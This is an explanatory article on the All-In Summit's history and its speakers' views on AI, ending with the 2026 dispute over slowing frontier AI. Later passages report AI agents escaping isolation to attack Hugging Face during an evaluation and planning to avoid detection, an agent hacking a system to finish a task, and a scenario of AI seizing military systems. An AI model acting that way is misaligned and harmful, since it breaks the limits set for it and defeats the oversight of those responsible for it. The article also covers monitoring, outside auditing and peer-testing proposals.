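# The All-In Summit, 2022–2026: its history and what its speakers said about AI

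## What the All-In Summit is and how it has been run

The All-In Summit is a conference on technology, business and politics that the four hosts of *All-In*, an American podcast, have run every year since 2022. The hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are all technology investors. They spend much of the programme on stage interviewing company founders, fund managers, politicians and occasionally scientists or journalists. The first summit took place in Miami Beach, Florida, in May 2022, and the four since then were in Los Angeles, always in September. ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference with almost the same name, is a separate event.

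The summit matters to the politics of AI because many of its speakers, though not all, are pro-acceleration, meaning they favour fast development of AI with few new legal limits. Much of the discussion concerns compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models). At the 2026 summit, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Trump used part of the call to criticise states that had refused permits for new data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

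### The podcast and its hosts

*All-In* began in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when four friends who often played poker together started meeting over Zoom instead. La Roche, a former business journalist, gives this account in *The All In Summit will be this generation's version of the Berkshire Hathaway annual meeting*, a report on the first summit. The show became a weekly discussion of technology, markets and politics, and founders and investors made up much of its early audience.

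Calacanis is an entrepreneur and angel investor who puts his own money into very young companies. Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs the investment firm Social Capital. Sacks was an early executive at PayPal and is a partner at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He has also advised the Trump administration on technology. Friedberg ran The Climate Corporation, an agricultural data business, and then founded The Production Board, a holding company for food, farming and life-science ventures. In the August 2025 All-In episode *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom's 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*, Calacanis asked Palihapitiya about his newer company, the software business 8090, and Friedberg said that his own newer company, Ohalo, was increasing production of potato seed.

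All-In (2024) promised that the summit would connect "the All-In community with the world's most influential thinkers". The organisers probably had a commercial reason too. The podcast carried no advertising in 2022, when La Roche put its following at more than 178,000 subscribers, and a ticketed event was an obvious way to earn money from so many loyal listeners.

The summit also helped the hosts' other businesses. *All-In Summit 2024* (Sharp, 2024), an investor's account of the third edition, called the event "a supremely clever piece of brand-building". The hosts told the audience that the podcast's growing following had raised their profiles and helped their companies. By the second day they were selling $1,200 bottles of All-In tequila from the stage, which Sharp's neighbour guessed might cost $20 each to make. Sharp concluded that the attendees "were the product", but reported that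 nobody minded.

Palihapitiya admitted on stage at the first summit, in Miami Beach, that he had worried no one would care enough to turn up. An employee of a software firm wondered in Simple Thread's *Takeaways from All In Summit* whether there would be another.

### The five editions

Most of the available information about the summit's dates and terms comes from the organisers' own web pages. These are good evidence for what the organisers decide, such as when and where the summit happens, what a pass costs, who may apply and whom they have invited, but poor evidence for who came and worse for what the event achieved. In *Group Sales*, All-In's pitch to companies for the 2025 summit, the organisers called the event "invite-only" and wrote that it had sold out every year. But anyone could apply, and the organisers gave no count of seats or sales. A speaker list published in advance shows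 only who is expected to speak, and the organisers opened applications for 2024 before they had a list to show.

The hosts were not keen on outside reporting at first. In August 2022, an editor at The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Calacanis whether the four would sit for a profile. He replied that they had decided to "let the pod speak for itself".

Attendance figures therefore come from people who attended. For 2022, Simple Thread's employee wrote that the organisers admitted only 700 people, and La Roche also gives 700. The 2024 figure of 1,950 comes only from Sharp, who does not give a source for it. It is too exact to be a guess, but it is less certain than the 2022 figure.

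The 2025 summit was held at the Shrine Auditorium and Expo Hall, a historic Los Angeles venue. All-In (2025) told applicants that "this year" it was transforming the Shrine into a campus for the event, and All-In (2026) announced that the summit "returns" there. Some published lists wrongly place the 2025 summit at Royce Hall, the concert hall at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the hosts had held the previous two, probably because their compilers reused the earlier venue.

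Two companies with a stake in the event give the dates of the 2026 summit as 13 to 15 September. IREN, a data-centre company, does so in a competition notice, *Win a ticket to the All-In Summit* (2026), which also names the Shrine as the venue. Chef Robotics, an exhibitor, does so in *All-In Summit* (2026), an invitation to watch a kitchen robot at work. The dates also fit the news coverage, as *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) places Huang's interview on Monday 14 September.

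| Edition | Dates | City | Venue | Attendance | Ticket price | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15–17 May | Miami Beach | New World Symphony | about 700 | $7,500 | Attendance: Simple Thread and La Roche. Price: La Roche |
| 2023 | 10–12 September | Los Angeles | Royce Hall, UCLA | | | |
| 2024 | 8–10 September | Los Angeles | Royce Hall, UCLA | 1,950 | $7,500 | Attendance: Sharp. Dates and price: All-In |
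| 2025 | 7–9 September | Los Angeles | Shrine Auditorium and Expo Hall | | about $7,500 | Dates: All-In. Venue: All-In. Price: magazine coverage |
| 2026 | 13–15 September | Los Angeles | Shrine Auditorium and Expo Hall | | | Dates: IREN and Chef Robotics. Venue: All-In |

An empty cell means that no reliable figure exists. For 2026, the closest thing to a head count comes from *Трамп особисто зателефонував голові Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the call, which says Huang told Trump that thousands of people were applauding. Huang was flattering a president over a speakerphone, so his remark is weak evidence of attendance, though a crowd in the thousands would not be surprising after 1,950 in 2024.

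Attendance nearly tripled between the first summit and the third, while the list price stayed the same. All five summits ran from Sunday to Tuesday, and Sunday has tended to be the lighter day. For 2024 the organisers advertised two days of talks and three nights of parties, and Calacanis told listeners in August 2025 that Monday and Tuesday were the main days. If 2026 followed the same plan, Trump's call came on the first full day.

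### Getting in

Individuals have needed more than the money for a ticket to attend. The organisers set up an application process for the first summit, which the Simple Thread employee understood as a way to shape the guest list and limit imbalances in who attended. By the employee's account, women made up 40% of the audience in 2022, about twice the share at technology conferences that boast about how many women attend.

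The terms of admission have changed since then. For 2024 the organisers sold one kind of pass, at $7,500, and said they would review applications from 18 April in the order they arrived. By 2025 they were describing the process as "competitive" and the audience as "hand-selected". Applicants that year could choose between a Summit Pass, for founders, executives and other leaders, and a Scholarship Pass, for promising people early in their careers who could not afford the full price. Athletic Brewing, a beer company, sponsored the scholarships. In August, with a few places left, Calacanis asked listeners not to apply for a scholarship if they could afford a regular ticket. For 2026 the organisers advertised a single Attendee Pass and did not mention scholarships alongside it.

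People could also get in without going through the selection process. A company that bought ten or more tickets for 2025 got automatic approval for its staff, without applications, and its logo on the backdrop for guest photographs. IREN gave away two tickets for 2026 for the best answers, in 100 words or less, to the question "What's AI's next big thing?" It is therefore fair to call admission "competitive" for individual applicants, but misleading to say so of the whole audience.

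The pass covers a lot besides the talks. The organisers have advertised dinners at Los Angeles restaurants, parties, hot lunches, shuttle buses, help with hotel rooms and a poker tournament, which they describe each time as the biggest yet. They have put increasing emphasis on organised networking, which for 2026 included dinners for people with a shared interest. This makes sense, since anyone can watch the talks later for free.

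### What the tickets bring in

At the list price, 1,950 tickets come to about $14.6 million, which is an upper bound on ticket income for 2024. Sharp wrote as though everyone had paid in full, but the hosts are unlikely to have charged their speakers. Calacanis also said a year later that Athletic Brewing was paying for scholarships "again," which implies that some earlier attendees had not paid in full.

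The first summit gives some idea of how much discounted passes can reduce revenue. Seven hundred tickets at $7,500 would have brought in $5.25 million. But La Roche, who seems to have been one of the scholarship holders, reports that 300 of the 700 had scholarships and paid around $600 each on average. With $3 million from the 400 people at full price and about $180,000 from the rest, the total would be roughly $3.2 million, about 39% less. The same proportion of scholarships in 2024 would have cut $14.6 million to about $8.9 million. The proportion was probably lower by then, with the event established and a single price on sale, so the 2024 figure should lie somewhere between the two.

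The summit earns money from sponsors as well as tickets, but this is income before costs. Friedberg said in August 2025 that the coming summit would be "very expensive to put on" and thanked the sponsors who were helping to pay for it. The hosts named several, including Solana, a cryptocurrency network, and OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Google Cloud was building what Calacanis called a mini campus at the venue and offering startups $350,000 in computing credits. The sponsors' fees and the cost of the parties are not public, so nobody outside the company can work out what the hosts earn.

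### The free recordings

The hosts release summit sessions free online. On 7 June 2022, three weeks after the first summit closed, All-In (2022) released a talk by Antonio Gracias, an early investor in Tesla, on its regular podcast feed, with the audience's questions and a link to a YouTube playlist of the summit. The organisers have continued to do this, and their page for the 2026 summit linked to sessions from all four earlier years. All-In distributes its episodes through YouTube, Spotify and Apple Podcasts, and has accounts on X, Instagram and TikTok.

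The summit therefore has a small paying audience and a very large potential one. In 2022 the podcast had about 250 subscribers for every person in the hall. By 2026 its YouTube channel alone had more than a million subscribers, over 500 times the number of people who attended in 2024. Many subscribers will have skipped any given session, but a chief executive or politician who speaks at the summit is still speaking mainly to people outside the hall, and presumably knows it.

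The recordings also let anyone check what a speaker said on stage, but not what was said at the dinners. Footage sometimes reaches the wider audience the same day. On the day Trump called Huang, Scribner worked from video already circulating on social media, and The Straits Times illustrated its story with a frame from the podcast's X account.

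## What speakers said about AI from 2022 to 2025

AI was a minor subject at the first summit and one of the largest by the fourth. The first summit took place in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention. The speakers came mainly from technology and finance, and AI seems to have come up only in passing. They included Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and was then buying Twitter; Ryan Petersen, who ran Flexport, which arranges freight for other companies; and Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, who returned a year later with a talk that dealt with AI.

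### Gurley on regulatory capture, 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to regulate AI. Gurley distrusted the request. His talk that September, "2,851 Miles", was named after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. It was about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he had the audience shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent.

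Gurley started with a company Benchmark had invested in, Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment would have let cities offer free Wi-Fi across their centres. Hundreds of mayors were interested. In Philadelphia, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from Tropos and companies like it, and other states soon passed similar laws. Gurley took the general rule from George Stigler, a Nobel laureate in economics, who held that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit.

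Gurley gave three more examples, according to TubeGraph, a website with machine-made summaries of the podcast's videos. Congress meant the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to increase competition, but within five years the four largest companies' market share had risen from 48% to 85%. Venture capital for telecoms equipment then fell to almost nothing. In 2009 the federal government began paying doctors to adopt electronic health records, and Gurley argued that the features it required suited Epic Systems, the established supplier, and kept out startups, which usually begin with simpler products. His last example was COVID-19 antigen tests. Germany validated 96 suppliers and a test there cost 75 euro cents, while the US regulator approved only a few, mainly Abbott, and Americans paid far more. Gurley pointed out that the American official responsible had once worked at Abbott.

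The Pennsylvania case supports Stigler's rule well, because the companies lobbied for a law that shut out a rival. The other cases are weaker evidence. Telecoms shares crashed in the early 2000s, which would have cut investment under any rules. An official's old job doesn't prove favouritism, and a regulator that set a stricter standard for accuracy would also have approved fewer tests.

Gurley then applied the argument to AI. He showed a New York Times article about Altman's Senate testimony and said that Altman was "just getting started". He said the big AI companies were criticizing open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, in their meetings with the government. He thought they did so because open source was the biggest threat to their business, since a startup that can build on a free model doesn't need to rent one from OpenAI or Google. He called Llama 2, an open model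 from Meta, "super interesting". If the leading companies shaped the rules for AI, he expected those rules to hold back open models, and he warned that killing innovation would also kill prosperity.

The discussion after the talk turned to Altman's idea of a federal agency that would set standards for releasing AI software. One speaker feared that, because nearly all new software would soon involve AI, such an agency would leave the federal government running the whole software industry, much as it oversees drug companies or defence contractors. TubeGraph's machine-generated summary attributes this argument to Gurley, but such summaries can easily credit a guest with a host's words, and only the recording can reliably confirm who said it. Neither Mollman nor TubeGraph mentions any objection from the hosts.

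In OpenAI's defense, Altman had told lawmakers that he didn't want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, although they would still have to comply with some rules. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in March that releasing models openly was a bad idea because they would eventually become powerful enough for someone to do great harm with them quite easily. But he also admitted that competition was, for the moment, a stronger reason than safety for keeping models closed, which is roughly what Gurley suspected.

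Even so, Gurley's argument is mostly about motives. A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, and his four cases are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Fortune (2023), which saw the talk as part of a wider campaign against AI regulation that month, quoted a blog post with a better argument. Its author accepted that AI was an existential risk over decades, but opposed regulating it so soon because the most advanced work would move abroad. That argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, though it assumes that other countries would be more lenient. Gurley also had an interest of his own, since, as Mollman noted, venture capitalists stand to gain if the AI startups they fund can challenge the leaders.

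Gurley ended by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington, and the audience loved it. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches startup founders, wrote in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that he thought this was poor advice for a startup entering a regulated market, where it has to deal with government.

### The 2024 sessions

Regulatory capture came up again in 2024, when Sharp called it a key theme of the conference, though his example was electric aircraft waiting for American approval rather than AI. He paraphrased some of the speakers, so his account is more reliable for their arguments than for their exact words.

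Musk, who had also appeared in 2023, gave the starkest warning, putting the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at 20%. In the same session he said that AI was improving faster than any technology he had seen and could push the cost of goods and services towards zero. He thought humanoid robots were the biggest opportunity of the coming years. He said they could walk dogs and help with childcare, and could become as common as smartphones. Tesla was developing such robots, and Musk admitted that he was sometimes optimistic about delivery dates.

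Sharp describes Musk's warning of a one-in-five chance of extinction from AI as a note of caution in a session that went on to government debt, free speech and the "million little regulations" that Musk said were holding the country back. Musk saw no conflict between fearing AI and wanting fewer rules in general, so his views didn't fit neatly with either the pro-acceleration camp or its opponents.

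Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, worried instead that his company was too careful. He had gone back to work there on AI, which he called the most exciting thing he had ever worked on. He said Google had more or less invented language models but had been too timid to deploy them, and that it needed to take risks and put up with some embarrassment. He also complained that Google's engineers didn't use AI enough to write code. That changed quickly, and in May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

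Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, used his session to present a product called Agentforce. He said it would connect a company's applications by itself and solve complex problems without hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. This was a very strong promise for software built on language models, and it came from someone selling the product. Nikesh Arora, who ran the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, was more restrained. He expected the winners to be companies whose models solved real problems at a reasonable price, and he thought training costs would fall.

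Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, gave the most concrete evidence about AI that year. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had already driven 22 million miles without a human driver, with 73% fewer injuries than human-driven cars and 83% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

In 2024, Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, compared AI to the internet in 1999. He said AI would transform the world within 20 years, but that nobody could tell which companies would succeed. He called both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI's future "excuses for laziness".

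JD Vance, then the Republican nominee for vice president, called the United States "massively overregulated". He agreed that the big technology companies threatened free speech, but thought that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had gone too far in blocking mergers. "We need exits," he said, meaning the company sales and stock-market listings that let investors take their money out. Sharp reports no remarks by Vance specifically about AI, but the policies Vance favoured would have suited AI companies and their investors, many of whom were presumably in the audience.

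### Hassabis on the distance to AGI, 2025

Hassabis gave the most detailed account of AI's limits at any of these summits when Friedberg interviewed him in September 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Friedberg asked him about the view of Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away. AGI usually means a system that can match people across almost all intellectual work.

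Hassabis thought general intelligence would take five to ten years and would probably need one or two breakthroughs beyond making existing models larger. Rival companies were calling their models "PhD intelligences", which he dismissed as "a nonsense". He said the models had some abilities at that level, but chatbots could still make mistakes in school maths if a question was phrased in a certain way, which a general intelligence shouldn't do. The models also couldn't keep learning after training.

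His main doubt was about creativity. AI could perhaps prove a conjecture that someone gave it, he said, but it couldn't yet come up with an important new one. He proposed testing this by training a model only on what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it arrived at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Another test was to ask AI to invent a game as elegant as Go. AlphaGo, his company's program, had found new strategies for Go when it beat a world champion, but inventing the game would be a much greater feat.

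Friedberg then raised a common doubt at the time, that the leading models were converging and each generation was improving less on the last. Hassabis said his company wasn't seeing this internally. He had an incentive to say so even if it were false, but he was right. By May 2026 Axios was describing the pace of development as "clearly accelerating", and the best models no longer have much trouble with school maths.

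Hassabis's forecast for AGI points to 2030 at the earliest, so it is too early to judge. In May 2026 he described the progress so far as "soft self-improvement", with AI helping engineers to build better AI. Axios added that the systems were not yet improving on their own. Hassabis told Axios that self-improving systems brought risks as well as faster research. He had said much less about risk at the summit, where he promised great benefits for science if companies built AGI "in the right way". Friedberg didn't ask what the wrong way would look like, which may partly explain the difference.

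Hassabis was also more cautious than Musk about robots. He expected a "wow moment" within a couple of years and, eventually, millions of robots at work. But he said the models still needed to be more reliable, and that a company that built a large factory too early could be making an obsolete design six months later. Friedberg suggested that robotics was at the stage personal computers had been at in the 1970s. Hassabis more or less agreed, but thought that ten years of progress might now take one year.

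### Chips, power and China

Arguments about compute at the summit began with who was making money from it. Thiel said in 2024 that Nvidia was earning more than 120% of all the profits in AI. The share could exceed 100% because other companies' losses made the industry's total profit smaller than Nvidia's. Thomas Laffont, of the investment firm Coatue, said the main stock index had risen about 120% since 2019, while shares of unprofitable technology companies had fallen 61%. A few giants such as Nvidia therefore accounted for much of the gain.

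By 2025 the worry had moved to electricity. Friedberg told Hassabis that the number one topic in technology seemed to be where the power would come from, and asked whether more efficient models might reduce demand. Hassabis said models had become 10 or even 100 times more efficient in two years for the same performance. One method is distillation, in which a company trains a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one.

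He said total demand was still rising because nobody had reached AGI yet and laboratories kept training and testing their most advanced models at ever larger scale. Wider use can also outweigh the savings. If an answer takes a tenth of the electricity but people ask for twenty times as many, consumption doubles. Arora's forecast of cheaper training was therefore right for a model of a given ability but a poor guide to what the leading laboratories spend.

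Hassabis also predicted that over ten years AI would save far more energy than it used, through better-run grids, new materials and new sources of power. He gave no figures, and the ten years do not end until 2035. Demand for power has persisted, and a year later data centres were contentious enough for Trump to bring them up in his call to Huang.

Speak AI's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI’s Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*, a machine transcript of another 2025 session, includes advertisements for eight sponsors. Three of them (Google Cloud, Oracle and IREN) sell compute. Hassabis works for Google, but he would have been an obvious guest anyway, and no recording can show whether sponsorship helps anyone get on stage. All-In promised "unfiltered conversations" and a few surprise guests that year, but did not explain how the hosts choose speakers.

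The sharpest disagreement was about China. Thiel said in 2024 that the United States and China were sleepwalking into a conflict, and that separating their economies was inevitable but would be painful and raise prices. Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was much calmer in 2025. "There's no such thing as winning the race," he said of AI, according to Telecomlive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says* (2025). He called it a long marathon in which how fast a country adopts AI matters more than who has the most powerful model. He thought the United States should concentrate on adoption instead of spending billions on ever larger models.

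Calacanis was sympathetic, and asked why Americans could only talk about China as a bitter rival. Tsai understood the fear that economic and technological strength would turn into military strength. But he argued that China had not started a war in decades and cared mainly about its own development, and that many Chinese felt the United States was trying to hold their economy back. The Speak AI transcript sometimes has "Ai" where Tsai said "China", so one line seems to call AI a "technology juggernaut" when he was talking about China.

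Sacks disagreed when Calacanis asked for his view, "not in any official capacity". He cited the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who had spoken at the 2024 summit. Sacks said that no higher authority protects one country from another, so each tries to be as powerful as it can, and that the United States does not tolerate equals. Both countries can grow richer at once, but in his view one country's gain in power is to some degree the other's loss.

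The two men were closer on economics than this suggests, but they disagreed about whether AI is mainly a source of wealth or of power. If AI mostly makes businesses more productive, both countries can gain, and Tsai's comparison to a marathon is fair. But if it decides military strength, a lead of just a few months could matter a great deal, even if both economies are growing.

Tsai's measure of success also favors Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models for others to build on. Still, he has proved partly right. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Chinese open models might be starting to edge out closed American ones, and that Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen as good, fast and cheap. One customer's praise is weak evidence, but the trend has continued. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, though the strongest models overall are American and some months ahead.

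## The 2026 summit and the dispute over slowing AI

The 2026 summit opened the day after Dario Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI models. The hosts asked the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX about the idea, and none fully supported Amodei's plan.

### The essay and the first reactions

The dispute began at Amodei's company, Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in early September, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

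In a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that the leading laboratories give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He also proposed that democratic governments help the companies coordinate, then try to bring in authoritarian governments, though he admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get. He asked for an antitrust waiver, an exemption from competition law that would let rivals work together on safety.

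Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments. He stressed that progress would still be rapid, though safety measures would make it slower than it could be. Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that each company should make its own models safe.

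Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI on Sunday 13 September, when reporters asked him about it at his golf resort in Ireland. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen.

Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, also responded that weekend. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted, but to stop asking for favours in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks rejected both an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process for new models.

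### Trump's call to Huang

Huang's interview took place the next morning. The audience gave him a standing ovation, and a host joked that only Trump, Jesus and Huang could make the podcast interrupt its normal schedule. These details come from 龙's *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, a Chinese report with a slightly abridged transcript of the interview.

Huang was explaining Nvidia's strategy when Trump phoned him. Kobie (2026) recounts in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* that Huang put Trump on speakerphone and told him he was "speaking with the world". Trump joked that Huang could design the most complex chip in the world but "can't figure out how to put you on speaker".

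Trump then turned to the warnings about AI. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and neither would AI. He added, "The whole thing is a hoax." He said opposing AI helped those who would prefer that the country not succeed, who might be "political people" or China. Huang assured him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded, according to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang also promised Trump that every industry, company, state and person in America would win in the AI race.

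Trump spent much of the call on data centres. He said they made people and states wealthy, and called them "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and bigger than the internet. He also said about $20 trillion of investment was coming into the United States, compared with less than $1 trillion under the previous administration. Twenty trillion dollars is roughly two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year, so the figure could only be a total of promises spread over many years.

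None of the coverage mentions Trump giving evidence that China was behind the calls for pacing. The most prominent calls had come from the heads of two of the leading American AI companies, which would be unlikely to help China with such a scheme.

It is unclear whether Huang endorsed the word "hoax". According to 龙, Huang said after the call that Trump had seen through the hoax and that it took courage to hold this position when polls showed most people against it. The Straits Times reports a much weaker statement, that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. The English report is probably more reliable because the Chinese wording is a translation, but in both accounts Huang sided with the president.

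### Huang's case against the warnings

Huang was more careful in the rest of the interview. When Palihapitiya opened by asking about Amodei's essay, Huang replied that its passages on safety should be taken very seriously. He praised Coxon's "great courage". He said that a laboratory that felt "out of control" was free to pause or slow down, but that fast innovation or safety was a false choice.

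He objected mainly to the forecasts. He said the 10% figure for extinction was made up, and irresponsible because words like "researcher" and "laboratory" gave it undeserved authority. He then listed predictions that he said had failed. AI was supposed to replace radiologists within five years, but hospitals need more of them than ever. It was supposed to write 90% of code within a year and to eliminate half of entry-level jobs within months. People had also called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release.

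He was right about radiologists and GPT-2. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the coding forecast was too early rather than wrong. Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs gave a range of one to five years, which has not ended. A bad forecast about jobs is also weak evidence about whether people can control a much more capable system.

Huang's complaint about the 10% figure is fair in one respect, because nobody can measure how often AI causes extinction, so any number is a personal judgment. That includes the estimate he gave CBS later that week, when he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

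His best argument was about engineering. Laboratories that had started out doing research were now building products, and he expected some mistakes. He mentioned four incidents at one laboratory and a more serious one at another. In each case, he said, the company should find the root cause and fix it, with better sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model) and constant monitoring. He believed the companies had already done this. If a laboratory concluded that it couldn't control its models, he thought other engineers should go in and help.

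Huang also said that regulation should deal with problems that had actually occurred. He said these had all come from the frontier laboratories, which build the most advanced models, and that nobody else had enough compute to cause trouble on that scale. Huamani quotes him as saying, "We don't need any new laws." But if he is right about where the problems come from, a law covering only a handful of companies would deal with most of the risk and leave startups alone, so his argument supports narrow regulation better than it supports none.

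Huang was least convincing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He called it a set of sensible techniques, such as letting a model learn from its own experience, and said people had "weaponised" the term to suggest a process out of control. To reassure people, he said a company must test a product before releasing it.

But tests before a public release come too late to prevent some failures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

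Huang was defending his company's sales as well as an opinion. Nvidia's chips run most of the leading models, and its shares fell 3.4% on the day of the interview as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending. Nvidia also depends on business from the laboratories he was criticising, and 澎湃新闻 reports that it was considering an investment in Anthropic. This may be why he called the laboratories extraordinary companies and said it was a pity to have the argument in public.

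He wanted companies to sort out such matters quietly. That fits poorly with his praise for Coxon, who had made his concerns public.

Huang's emphasis kept changing after the summit. He called for AI development "as fast as we can" in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. But on 23 September, Dina (2026) reported in *Don't ship the product* that Huang had told the journalist Ezra Klein that a laboratory that couldn't control its models shouldn't release them. He also supported outside auditors. These positions are compatible if he thinks control is a solvable problem and each company should solve it for itself.

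### Nadella on stopping for bugs

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closer than Huang to accepting that a laboratory might have to stop. 林 (2026) published his interview in Chinese translation as *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权*. In it, Nadella compared an agent that hacks a system to finish its task to a bug in a database. If a database bug could destroy customers' data, the only choice would be to stop and fix it, and he thought laboratories should do the same. He also wanted independent testing and continuous records of agents' actions that auditors could check.

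The comparison makes stopping sound like normal professional practice, which may have persuaded this audience better than talk of extinction. But a database bug can't plan how to avoid detection, as Musk told the summit the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done. Nadella also admitted that engineers do not yet fully understand how the intelligence they produce works, so they may not know when they have fixed it.

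Asked whether frontier development needed to slow down, he said the most important thing was to spread the technology widely, with competition between open and closed models. On social media he welcomed "deliberate pacing", but said it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Based on coverage of the summit, nobody seems to have argued on stage for the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed.

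### Musk's plan for rivals to test one another

Musk gave the strongest warning of the summit, as he had in 2024. He joined remotely about half an hour into an in-person interview with Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president. Chinese reports date the session to 15 September, probably using Beijing time, but SmokingJoe (2026) posted a summary of All-In's recording, *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review*, on an American forum late on the 14th, California time.

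Shotwell talked about using AI to design rockets and putting supercomputers in orbit to avoid the land costs and regulations that hold up data centres on Earth. Musk was in Memphis, living in a trailer while he helped to install AI chips. He also discussed Terafab, a chip-making project in Austin that SpaceX and Tesla share. He said existing factories were running at full capacity, so the companies had to make their own chips or stop expanding. The research factory might produce something useful by the end of 2027, but not in large volumes.

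Musk was adding compute as fast as he could while warning about what it might produce. Asked what he had meant by "Dario is right", he said he agreed that AI was very dangerous and that the risk could grow exponentially, but he was not endorsing a particular plan for regulation. His later clarification on X had received much less attention. 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* includes an edited transcript of this exchange. News reports that list Musk among supporters of a slowdown therefore overstate his agreement with Amodei.

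A host asked how AI could get from hacking computers to killing everyone. Musk suggested that it might take control of military systems. The host objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they presumably still get software updates. The host conceded the point. Musk's argument shows that such a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is.

One host also found it strange that people would put the risk of destroying humanity at 10% while selling shares to investors. (澎湃新闻 attributes this remark to Musk, but 李's transcript, which marks each change of speaker, attributes it to a host.) Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing that could raise up to $100 billion. Huang had made a similar point about cybersecurity a week earlier, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," according to Scribner. Commercial motives deserve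 suspicion, but a wish to sell shares does not explain why Coxon resigned, and Altman gave safety as one reason for not listing OpenAI's shares in 2026.

Musk proposed that companies test one another's models. Before releasing a model, a company would give competitors access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. Each competitor would run its own safety tests and warn of any problems it found. The companies could also publish their testing tools for others to use. Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese firms as possible participants.

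Musk had already raised the idea in July, when he told The Economist that the companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, with government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He suggested then that competitors get a week or two with each model. He thought they would understand it better than officials would and would have a reason to keep each other honest.

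At the summit he said that a company can't reliably evaluate its own models, just as writers stop seeing their own mistakes. A developer that keeps adjusting a model to pass the same tests may make it better at those tests but no safer. Rivals using different tests would be more likely to find dangerous abilities that the developer had missed or chosen not to disclose. They could also check whether the developer was exaggerating what its model could do.

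Musk's model for this was the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system to head off government censorship. He said AI companies could start immediately, without waiting for a United Nations meeting, and that Congress might create a regulator later. The plan's main advantage is that it could start quickly. Amodei's evaluators could see much more from inside a company, but his wider plan also needed help from governments.

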